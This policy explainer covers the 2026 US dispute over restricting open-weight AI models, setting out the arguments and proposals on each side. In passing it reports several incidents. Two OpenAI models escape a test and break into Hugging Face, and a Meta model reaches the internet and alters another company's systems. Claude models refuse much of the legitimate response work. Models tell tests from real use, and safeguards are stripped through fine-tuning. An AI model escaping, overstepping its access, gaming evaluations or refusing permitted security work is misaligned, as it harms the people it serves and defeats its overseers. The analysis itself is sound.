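# Should powerful open-weight AI models be banned on safety grounds?

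## Open-weight models and the 2026 dispute over banning them

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, copy and alter, because its developer has released the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, meaning that the companies keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced an open-weight model that came close to the leading American models, and within days officials, companies and researchers in the United States were arguing about a ban. They used "ban" to mean quite different measures, and their reasons for wanting or opposing these measures also varied widely.

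### Weights, hosts and copies

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them repeatedly, on thousands of specialised chips, until the program predicts text well. The trained model's abilities, such as translating a letter or finding a flaw in software, depend on these weights. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

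Most people use a hosted model, which stays on servers that someone else runs. A customer's software sends a request through an API (application programming interface), and the servers run the model and send back only the answer. A developer that hosts its own model can see each request, screen it for harmful content, close the accounts of customers who misuse the service, and quickly replace the model with a corrected version.

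Once the weights are published, requests no longer have to go through the developer. Users can run a copy on their own or rented machines, or buy access from a third-party host, a company that runs other developers' open-weight models for customers. For the customer, using a host is much like using the developer's own API, and the host can also screen requests. When users run their own copy, no host or developer screens their requests. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs its own customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese firm Alibaba, on servers in the United States, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families on similar terms.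 Such unpaid use is one reason spending figures are a poor measure of how widely these models are used.

"Customised" here usually means fine-tuned, or trained further to change how an existing model behaves, at a small fraction of the original cost. A firm might fine-tune a model on its own support tickets so that it answers in the firm's style. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, sometimes unintentionally.

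A model's size limits who can run it on their own hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model yet when it was released (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which is easy to copy between data centres but far too large for a home computer's memory. Smaller open-weight models run on a laptop.

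### From internal use to full release

AI models range from closed to open. The most closed models are used only inside the company that developed them. Others are shared with selected partners. Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which is unusually strong at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a handful of organisations under the name Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar consortium called Daybreak. By July 2026, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), federal officials had begun to decide who got access. Models offered through an ordinary API are more open, because any paying customer can use them. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, so customers can use an altered version while the developer keeps the weights.

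Past that point, developers release the weights, often with conditions. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, and Meta's licence for its Llama models also has a restrictive commercial clause (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). Other developers attach few conditions or none. The most open releases also include the training data and code, which "open source" strictly requires. Most models called open source do not meet that standard, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, a major publisher of open-weight models.

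The step from API access to downloadable weights matters more for safety than any other on the scale of openness, because it cannot be reversed. A company can release a closed model at any time, but no one can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Licence terms restrain only the users who choose to follow them.

### Which models come close to the frontier

Most open-weight models are small and cheap, and don't concern people worried about catastrophe. The dispute is about frontier-adjacent models, which are open-weight models whose abilities in risky fields approach or match those of the best models available (the "frontier"). Tse and colleagues limit their framework to these models to avoid burdening others who publish weights.

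These were among the leading open-weight models and model families in late 2026:

| Model or family | Maker | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China |
| GLM | Zhipu, also called Z.ai | China |
| Qwen | Alibaba | China |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | China |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France |
| Ergo | Amazon | United States |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | United States |
| Nemotron | Nvidia | United States |
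| Inkling | Thinking Machines | United States |

Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. In October 2026, their models took the top three places by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The Western entries are recent. Mistral released the trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's (2026) *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December.

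A place in the table does not make a model frontier-adjacent in dangerous abilities. A coding score is weak evidence of whether a model can help with a biological weapon, and even strong general performance can mislead. Kimi K3 ranked among the top three models in the world on several broad indexes, yet the British and American government testing institutes found it significantly below other frontier models at cyberattack, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported. Two months later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, cited an unnamed American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Only five months before, Mythos Preview's maker had judged it too dangerous for general release. The developer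 that tested Zhipu's model presumably competes with Zhipu, and the committees were making a case against Chinese models, but the US standards agency NIST also identified the model as the most cyber-capable open-weight release to date. Any rule aimed at frontier-adjacent models would therefore have to specify which abilities count and require continued testing of them.

### What "ban" can mean

A release ban forbids developers from publishing model weights. It applies before any copies exist, and only within the jurisdiction that enacts it. An American ban could prevent Amazon from publishing a successor to Ergo, but it would not stop Moonshot from publishing its own models.

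A use ban forbids running, hosting or buying a model that is already public. If it covered only third-party hosts, Airbnb could keep running the model on its own servers. If it covered all business use, Airbnb would have to find another model, while a criminal with a downloaded copy could still use it illegally. Either version could also be limited to models from a single country, but it would then not cover an equally dangerous French or American model.

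Nearly all the measures that US officials reportedly considered in the summer of 2026 would have restricted the use of Chinese models. Beijing, by contrast, was reportedly considering limits on release itself, through export controls on Chinese laboratories' most advanced weights. Sharma and Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, both mention these reports about Beijing.

The reasons given for these measures vary as much as the measures do, and include safety, commercial and geopolitical concerns. The safety worry is that someone will use a downloaded model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or that the model will itself behave dangerously, with no developer able to step in. On the commercial side, American laboratories complain that Chinese firms copied their models, and their critics answer that closed laboratories want the government to remove cheaper rivals.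 The geopolitical concerns are about power between states, including the fear that American industry will come to depend on Chinese technology as rural telephone carriers once depended on Huawei's equipment. The House committees' report is not alone in using all three kinds of argument at once.

An argument for restricting Chinese models is about safety if it would apply equally to American models of the same ability, but not if it would apply equally to Chinese models that could not hurt anybody. By that test, much of the summer's case for restriction had little to do with safety. A consistent safety rule would judge Ergo and Kimi by the same measurements. Whether such a rule should go as far as a ban is a separate question from whether Airbnb should be using Qwen.

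### July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights on the 27th. The company conceded that the model "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", but outside rankings placed it high enough to alarm its American competitors. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration were again looking for ways to cut US firms off from Chinese models. Officials who feared harming innovation had blocked several such efforts the year before, but some of those officials had since left.

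The same week, the White House defended open-weight models in general but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were possible. Uren quotes a person from OpenAI who doubted that distillation explained K3's performance, although OpenAI is one of the companies with the most reason to believe it.

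The industry's reply, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July and urges policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort, and Microsoft and Meta signed. Google and OpenAI added their names over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). OpenAI's signature seems inconsistent with an Axios story from the Wednesday before, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), which had put the company on Anthropic's side against the advocates of openness.

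On Monday 27 July, Moonshot published the weights on schedule. The same day Anthropic, the only frontier laboratory that had declined to sign the letter, released a statement in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. By the end of the month, Anthropic and the letter's signers both opposed a general ban but still disagreed about most of the underlying issues.

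### Where US policy stands in December 2026

No general ban followed. The AI framework that the White House settled on in August is voluntary, covers closed models before their release, and explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Sharma writes that every restriction Congress had enacted by September applied to the government's own purchasing, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems. Bessent had raised sanctions, but as of mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, the Entity List, but its weights remain free to download.

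The November proposals were milder than those of July. CNA's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that officials had discussed making American companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, which would discourage the practice without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The House committees were alarmed, but their first recommendation was to build an American alternative. However, on 2 December the Business Software Alliance was still asking lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, as Dille reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

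### Where the sides part

Leave aside trade and national origin, and what remains is a disagreement about facts, most of which evidence can at least narrow.

Closed laboratories say that they can offer very capable models through an API without intolerable misuse. If so, it seems fair to ask why they, or Moonshot, could not protect a released model just as well. The answer depends on whether the protection sits in the servers or in the weights, which raises the technical problem of whether anyone can build a safeguard into the weights that survives a determined effort to remove it.

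The safety case for banning open-weight models depends partly on how much a release adds to what criminals can already do with older models, search engines and their own skill, and it might add little. This added risk is called marginal risk. Estimates of it depend partly on how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, which Britain's AI Security Institute recently put at four to seven months.

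The sides also disagree about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. The letter's signers hold that defenders need models as good as those attackers have. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, where a defence can take years to build.

US lawmakers can forbid an American company to publish a model's weights, but they have much less control over a laboratory in Beijing, and even less over copies that people have already downloaded. Even someone who accepts every safety argument therefore has to ask what a ban would change.

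## The case for restricting dangerous open-weight models

The safety case against publishing some models' weights is short. Its supporters word it in different ways, but the strongest version runs roughly as follows:

1. Some abilities that AI models have, or will soon have, could let a few people cause mass harm.
2. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication.
3. A developer cannot monitor people who run their own copies of its model, or cut them off.
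4. The benefits of publishing a model with those abilities do not justify a danger that nobody can supervise or undo.
5. So developers should not publish such a model.

Premises 1 to 3 are claims of fact, though the claim about mass harm is partly a forecast. Premise 4 is a judgement about acceptable risk, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Several people who agree on all the facts still disagree about whether to restrict anything.

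The evidence on mass harm is stronger for cyberattacks than for biology. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written at the request of a group of governments, cites AI companies' own security analyses, which indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in real attacks. On biology, it reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make weapons. This is much weaker evidence than tests showing that the models would help. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei treats the cyber danger as proven by Anthropic's Mythos Preview but says only that biological risks "may soon follow".

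Hardly anyone disputes that publishing a model's weights is permanent. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) adds that a developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Anyone who wants to exploit the flaw has good reason to keep the old version.

Developers might not need to monitor users if the models themselves reliably refused dangerous requests, but at present they don't. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to build more open-weight models but grants that users can often remove the safeguards easily. A researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered, though this doesn't show that the answer would have worked.

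Defenders of openness have their strongest case against the judgement in premise 4. Axios noted that supporters of open weights see the developer's loss of control as the whole attraction, because no single company can decide who uses the model or how. One reply from advocates of restriction comes from Seger and colleagues, who argue that open release should be compared with other ways of getting its benefits, such as releasing a model in stages or giving outside researchers deeper access to it. If those deliver most of the benefit, publishing the weights adds less to weigh against the danger. They admit that the alternatives also have shortcomings.

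The other reply is that restricting models could protect liberty. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects governments to respond to dangerous public models by controlling people instead, through something close to total surveillance. He argues that holding the models back would have left everyone freer. He offers little evidence for his prediction about governments, but it gives someone who cares mostly about freedom a possible reason to favour restriction.

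### From forecast to present danger

Some people objected to open AI long before there was much to release. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander recalls opposing OpenAI's original 2016 plan to be open, when he and others assumed that anyone with the algorithms could run a frontier laboratory. Training turned out to take enormous computing power, so people who download a model today can use it but mostly cannot develop it further, which Alexander finds less frightening.

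The current argument for restriction took shape in 2023. That year, Amodei warned US senators that open release of frontier models was heading down a "very dangerous path", according to Noqta's *Amodei's Open-Source AI Warning Resurfaces, Igniting an 'Incumbent Moat' Backlash* (2026). In November, when Meta's Llama 2 was a prominent open release, Seger and colleagues published one of the first full statements of the argument. They wrote that open-sourcing had brought large net benefits for most software and that existing models arguably fell short of the most extreme risks, but that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to open-source, "at least initially". Such models might become safe to publish later, once society had better defences or researchers had better safeguards. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess how users might alter a model before deciding whether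 to release it, and governments to enforce safety measures through liability, licensing or fines where the stakes were high enough.

Forecasts made in 2023 about open models have now at least partly come true. Mowshowitz wrote in the summer of 2026 that open models would probably reach the level of Mythos Preview within a year. The House committees have since cited one developer's finding that a Zhipu model has already reached that level. But Mowshowitz, who was among those who issued early warnings, concedes that the level of ability at which open release becomes dangerous has turned out to be higher than he expected.

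### A ban on everything above a line

The most restrictive version would ban publishing any model above some level of ability, whatever its developer had done to make it safe. Few people openly advocate this. Alexander wrote, "Who's leading the other side? Nobody's admitted to it." The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the industry's July letter "pushback against an agenda that mostly doesn't exist".

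There are some exceptions, though none is clear-cut. *Frontier open-source and open-weight LLMs should be heavily regulated*, a personal opinion page by andreslanzos, says outright that these models should be banned, but ends by asking for the milder measures of licensed access and mandatory evaluation. Mowshowitz, a more serious advocate, holds that open-weight frontier models are unsafe and that "nothing can fix this". Yet he presents this as a fact people must weigh, and allows that someone might decide the danger is worth it. Leading laboratories or their allies may also have lobbied quietly for a ban, but the evidence is thin. The claim, which Lawfare relayed, comes from one anonymous source whom Axios described as close to the Trump administration.

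Even people who want far more drastic measures do not necessarily want to ban open-weight models. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) calls for a halt to frontier AI development but says a halt does not require banning open weights, because the systems closest to improving themselves are inside the big laboratories. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.

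The best argument for a fixed threshold is that tests can miss dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that this could happen because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A company can withdraw a hosted model that passed by mistake, but it can't recall published weights. This is a reason to leave a wide margin, although a fixed threshold has the same problem, since someone still has to measure whether a model exceeds it.

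Alexander accepts most of the factual premises but still opposes acting now. He argues that governments hate to prepare for disasters and overreact after them, so campaigners should demand pre-emptive action only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He thinks this is true of a takeover by superintelligent AI but not of criminal misuse of open weights. He expects that hackers would do billions of dollars of damage and the government would then step in. He also expects that an AI that doubled the effectiveness of biological attacks would arrive before one that multiplied it a thousandfold, and that the first deaths would lead to a ban.

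He acknowledges the main weakness of waiting, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the time models become mildly dangerous and the time they become extremely dangerous. A ban passed after the first attack would also do nothing about copies people had already downloaded. Waiting therefore works only if the models in circulation by then cannot yet be used to kill on a large scale.

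### A ban on models that fail a test

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees with the industry that banning open models as such is a terrible idea. But he argues that this doesn't justify exempting them from review, as the White House did in August.

MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet through a contractor's misconfiguration and altered an outside company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that this business decision should not exempt the newer model from the same tests. He would require an assessment of every capable model, open or closed, and ban those that fail.

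Seger and colleagues recommended in 2023 that testers assess an open model in the forms a determined user could give it, including with its safeguards removed. This addresses the usual objection that testing an open model is pointless because criminals will strip out whatever safeguards the testers saw. It is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, through distillation or fine-tuning. His answer is weak because a company that sells fine-tuning through its API can inspect what customers are doing and stop them, and distillation produces a different model, probably a less capable one.

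MacCarthy also argues that such a ban could be enforced. Users have to get the weights from somewhere, such as the model-sharing site Hugging Face, or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law applies to all these companies. For developers and servers abroad, he looks to cooperation with China. He compares the ban to gun laws, which work even though some criminals keep their guns. That comparison is persuasive if the aim is to reduce the number of users, but the worry about mass harm concerns a handful of people, who are the least likely to care that a download is illegal.

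Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* similarly proposes making access to the American market depend on passing tests for cyber risk, biological weapons and loss of human control. China would have little reason to call this unusual, since it already requires foreign and domestic developers to pass a content review before they offer a model to the public there. Regulators could also withdraw a model if later testing exposed a flaw. Withdrawing an open-weight model would stop American companies from selling or using it, but would not remove private copies.

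### Amodei's three measures

In Anthropic's 27 July statement, *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei rejected a general ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

His main worry in the statement is that an authoritarian government, above all China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression at home. This worry is not about open weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. His secondary worry is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they act on aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may add to these risks, because developers can hardly safeguard or monitor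 them and cannot withdraw them. But he sees no point in forbidding American businesses to use such models, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

He supports three measures:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. This mainly addresses the worry about authoritarian power, though he thinks it also helps indirectly against misuse, by hampering the training of models beyond the reach of US law.
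- **Action against distillation.** Governments should deter industrial-scale copying of American models, which he says can bring Chinese laboratories to within a few months of the US frontier.
- **Mandatory safety testing, for open and closed models alike.** The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. To be effective the testing would have to be global, and he thinks China might agree to some of it out of self-interest.

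Amodei argues that testing should settle whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it, and that neither question should "be decided in advance". The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly argues that regulation should focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than on openness alone.

### Whether mandatory testing is a hidden ban

Critics did not believe Amodei. The bluntest was the technology writer Mike Masnick (2026), who in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* accused the company of opposing a ban while trying to ban everything that makes the models good. His article, which Techdirt (2026) published two days after Amodei's statement, mostly leaves aside chip controls and focuses on distillation and mandatory testing. He argues that if testing catches dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation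 adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He also warns that mandatory testing can easily turn into paperwork that only the largest companies can afford.

Masnick is mostly right about distillation. Amodei defends a crackdown on it mainly as a way to hold back a rival state, and it would help Anthropic commercially whatever his motives. But it would not necessarily cripple open models. Masnick himself doubts that Moonshot had time to distil Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. If Chinese laboratories can get that close to the frontier without much copying, they could do so under a crackdown too. Just Security goes further than Masnick and interprets Anthropic's policy as a plan to ban Chinese models on unproven allegations. Amodei's statement calls for "policy interventions to deter this behavior" but does not specify them.

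The complaint about cost is weaker. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed obligations only for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Most start-ups would be exempt. Supporters of restriction have reason to worry about this exemption, since a smaller company could publish a dangerous model without falling under the rules. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

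David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has made the broader charge of regulatory capture and says Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in Fortune that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Amodei's later proposals would also place heavy demands on companies like his own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include outside evaluators inside the laboratories and speed limits on AI that improves itself, as well as testing. These proposals don't prove his motives are pure, but a company that wanted only to shut out cheap rivals would have little reason to ask for them.

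Alexander's criticism is harder to answer. He calls the July statement "ambiguous" because Amodei praised open models without dangerous capabilities at a time when the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei did not say in July what should happen to a model that fails, but in June he had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that its release "should be blocked or reversed". An open-weight release cannot be reversed, so blocking it is the only option.

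Anthropic's framework includes, among its options for lawmakers, an agency that could act when a model "as deployed" poses a significant risk of catastrophe, even with its safeguards active. If a hosted model and an open one were equally good at finding ways into power stations, the hosted model might pass because its developer screens requests and closes accounts. The open model would probably fail, because it would have to pass without any safeguard that users can remove. Above a certain level of ability, the same rule would work as a ban on releasing open models.

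Restricting dangerous models is still much narrower than banning all powerful open-weight models. A regulator who judged models on ability, for example, might have let Kimi K3 through, because its abilities at cyberattack were well below the frontier. But *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the British and American testing institutes released a preliminary assessment of the model four days before Moonshot published the weights. They found that its safeguards had failed to stop it from taking part in offensive cyber operations.

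More capable models could pass safety tests only if developers found safeguards that still work after the weights are published. Amodei thinks they might, and points to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable modules. Mowshowitz, who calls Amodei's position "entirely reasonable", thinks no such safeguard is possible. If he is right, honest testing would eventually have the same result as the category ban that Amodei rejects.

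## The case for keeping open release lawful

Most serious defenders of open release accept that it carries risks. They argue that open models have so far done enough good to justify them, and that a government should need strong evidence before it bans their publication. Many also fear what a handful of companies could do if nobody else had comparable AI.

### The July letter and its signers

The best-known statement of the case is the industry's July letter, hosted on Microsoft's website. The signers note that programmers who published their code in the 1980s rejected the belief that software would advance only under tight corporate control, and that open-source code now supports most of the internet. They want the United States to make a similar choice about AI. They argue that open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one, force developers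 and cloud companies to compete, and free customers from depending on a single provider.

They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the model and modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They ask policymakers to fund computing power and shared training data, to treat distillation as a normal technique unless someone uses it unlawfully, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They don't specify when a restriction would stop being premature. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which, taken literally, could rule out acting on a worrying test result alone.

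On the first day 25 companies signed, according to Lichtenberg (2026). By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 organisations, as EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reported. Many of them have an obvious commercial interest:

| Line of business | Some signers | What open weights offer them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell | More buyers of hardware |
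| Cloud and model hosting | Microsoft, Amazon, Together AI, Fireworks AI | Fees for running models that others paid to train |
| Model sharing | Hugging Face | More users for its platform |
| Open-weight development | Meta, Mistral | Freedom to publish their own models |
| Business use | DoorDash | Cheap models it can adapt |
| Venture capital | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Lower costs for the start-ups they back |

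Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, notes that Nvidia has a financial interest in open models because it would sell more chips if they spread AI more widely. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, finds self-interest on every side, including at OpenAI and Anthropic, because open models threaten their valuations. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, admits an interest too, because academic research depends on open models.

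None of this makes the signers wrong, but most of them profit from open models in general, and their defence is equally general. It is a good answer to anyone who wants to ban all open models, but it barely addresses MacCarthy and Amodei's proposal to test every capable model and block the ones that fail.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to businesses, has made a similar appeal. In its December request to lawmakers, which Dille reported, BSA mainly argued that open weights benefit industries of all kinds, partly by lowering costs. It had set out its reasoning in August in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026). It wants federal agencies to buy AI based on performance and security, whether or not the weights are open, and it wants the law to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release". A rule about conduct works well on a bank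 that deploys a model carelessly, but it reaches a criminal running their own copy only after the crime, if at all. BSA may partly accept this limitation, because in July it recommended to the Senate Commerce Committee "narrowly tailored safeguards" for frontier models that threaten national security.

### Cost and competition

Cheaper AI is the easiest benefit to document. Frank reports in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* that one start-up founder cut a personal AI bill from $800 a month to nothing. Lindy, which sells an AI assistant, replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Some large companies have reportedly spent hundreds of millions of dollars on closed models and used up annual research budgets within months.

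These are anecdotes, and companies still have to pay for hardware and electricity to run a free model. They are also much stronger evidence against some bans than others. Cutting American firms off from Chinese models would cost companies like Lindy a lot, but a rule against publishing models with dangerous abilities might cost them little, because most office work doesn't need such models. The July letter's signers themselves advise businesses to reserve frontier-scale models for hard problems and use smaller, specialised ones elsewhere.

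Open models also push down the price of closed ones, because customers can switch to them. An influential 2023 brief from researchers at Stanford and Princeton credited open models with limiting market concentration and speeding up innovation, according to ComplexDiscovery. Critics worry that free models will destroy the profits that pay for frontier research. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) responds with the standard economic argument that free substitutes are little threat if customers keep paying for the best models, and that if customers switch, the best models weren't worth the extra money.

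That answer assumes that open developers cover their own costs, which Artzi doubts. Volunteers could build open-source software because it took mainly time, whereas training a model takes expensive chips and a lot of energy. If Chinese laboratories rely on distillation, they are "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp", and if the Chinese state subsidises them, their prices are weak evidence of efficiency. Open-weight companies earn money by hosting models, adapting them for customers and selling agents, but Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) notes that investors value them far below OpenAI and Anthropic.

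Some developers now protect that income with licence terms. Kimi K3's licence, for example, sets an extra condition for large hosting businesses that applies above $20 million in revenue, according to Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026).

### Control over data and models

A hospital that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to send patient records to anyone. If it uses a hosted model, it has to trust the provider's promise to keep those records private. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, calls such promises "parchment guarantees" and contrasts them with the technical guarantee of data that never leaves the building. Local models also keep working when the internet fails. Brookings adds that a search-and-rescue drone can't always wait the few tens of milliseconds that a request to a distant server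 takes.

Customers can also modify an open model to suit their work. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers. Those figures count uploads, and nobody knows how many of the versions are any good, but they show that people use the freedom to modify, which a typical API offers only in part.

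A provider also decides what a hosted model may help with. In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by two OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. Anthropic's Claude models refused much of the work, and Hugging Face finished it with a version of Zhipu's open GLM-5.2.

Open weights give customers the least control over the most powerful models, which are the ones a ban would cover. Hardly any customer owns the machines to run a model as large as Kimi K3, so most would rent it from a third-party host and trust that host with their data. They could still change hosts and keep the same model, which customers of a closed model often can't do.

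### National independence

Governments that fear relying on another country's AI have a similar reason to like open weights. A foreign company can cut off access to its API, but a downloaded model keeps running. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that digital sovereignty depends on who controls software, not where it comes from. By that standard, a French ministry running the Chinese model Qwen on French servers is more independent than one that pays for an American API.

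American defenders of openness share that concern, but they want the world to run American open models and fear that domestic restrictions would hand the market to China. Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States. Those tariffs have raised prices at home while Chinese carmakers have taken over markets elsewhere. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

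This independence is temporary. The ministry can keep using the Qwen model it has, but it still needs Alibaba, or another developer with enormous computing power, to build the next one. If Beijing imposed the export controls it was reportedly considering, foreign users' existing models would still work but would fall further behind newer ones each month.

### Research that needs the weights

Someone studying a hosted model usually sees only its answers. A researcher who has the weights can also study what happens inside the model as it works, which is called interpretability research, and can alter the model to test whether its safeguards hold. Outside researchers can also check a developer's claims without asking permission. For example, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could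 steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with the Firefox browser. The experiment is evidence of the model's dangers and of the value of letting outsiders measure them.

A developer could give selected researchers the weights without publishing them, as Seger and colleagues suggested in 2023. That would preserve some of the benefit, but the developer would choose its own examiners. Academics can also learn much from older or weaker models that nobody proposes to ban, though their findings may not hold for the most capable ones. The research argument is therefore strong against a broad ban, but its strength against a narrow one depends on whether governments can make companies give access to researchers they would rather exclude.

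### A few companies with the most powerful AI

The political argument for open release is that AI may become so important that whoever controls access to it controls much else. A company with no serious rivals could raise prices, turn away customers it disliked, influence what millions of people read, and lobby for rules that only a company of its size could meet. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that open weights could be the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". The AI Frontiers essay warns of "digital feudalism", in which small businesses have to automate their work but can only rent the tools.

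Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, and federal officials' part in deciding who gets such models, are some evidence that companies and the government are already limiting who can use powerful AI. Whether or not those decisions were sensible, people outside the chosen group had no say in them. Publishing weights gives everyone else a fallback model that neither a company nor a government can easily take away.

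But the worst versions of this danger and of the danger from misuse are both forecasts. AI Frontiers dismisses fears of catastrophe as "speculative", yet much of its own case rests on a prediction of a feudal future. A fair comparison would hold both forecasts to the same standard.

It is also doubtful how much open weights spread power. Anyone can download a model, but very few organisations can train one, and a company with a million chips can run far more copies than a person with one computer. The essay concedes that only a few rich firms may be able to afford frontier training in the future, and that some of them may share their models only for a time. Open weights limit what closed companies can charge or forbid, but they don't make users as powerful as those companies.

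### Permitted by default

The AI Frontiers essay argues from these benefits that powerful open models "should be permitted by default". A government could restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures could not reduce. In judging this, the government would have to weigh proven risks against benefits and consider how reliable the estimates were. The essay argues that nobody would accept restrictions on speech, groceries or electricity without specific evidence of harm, and that AI deserves the same treatment.

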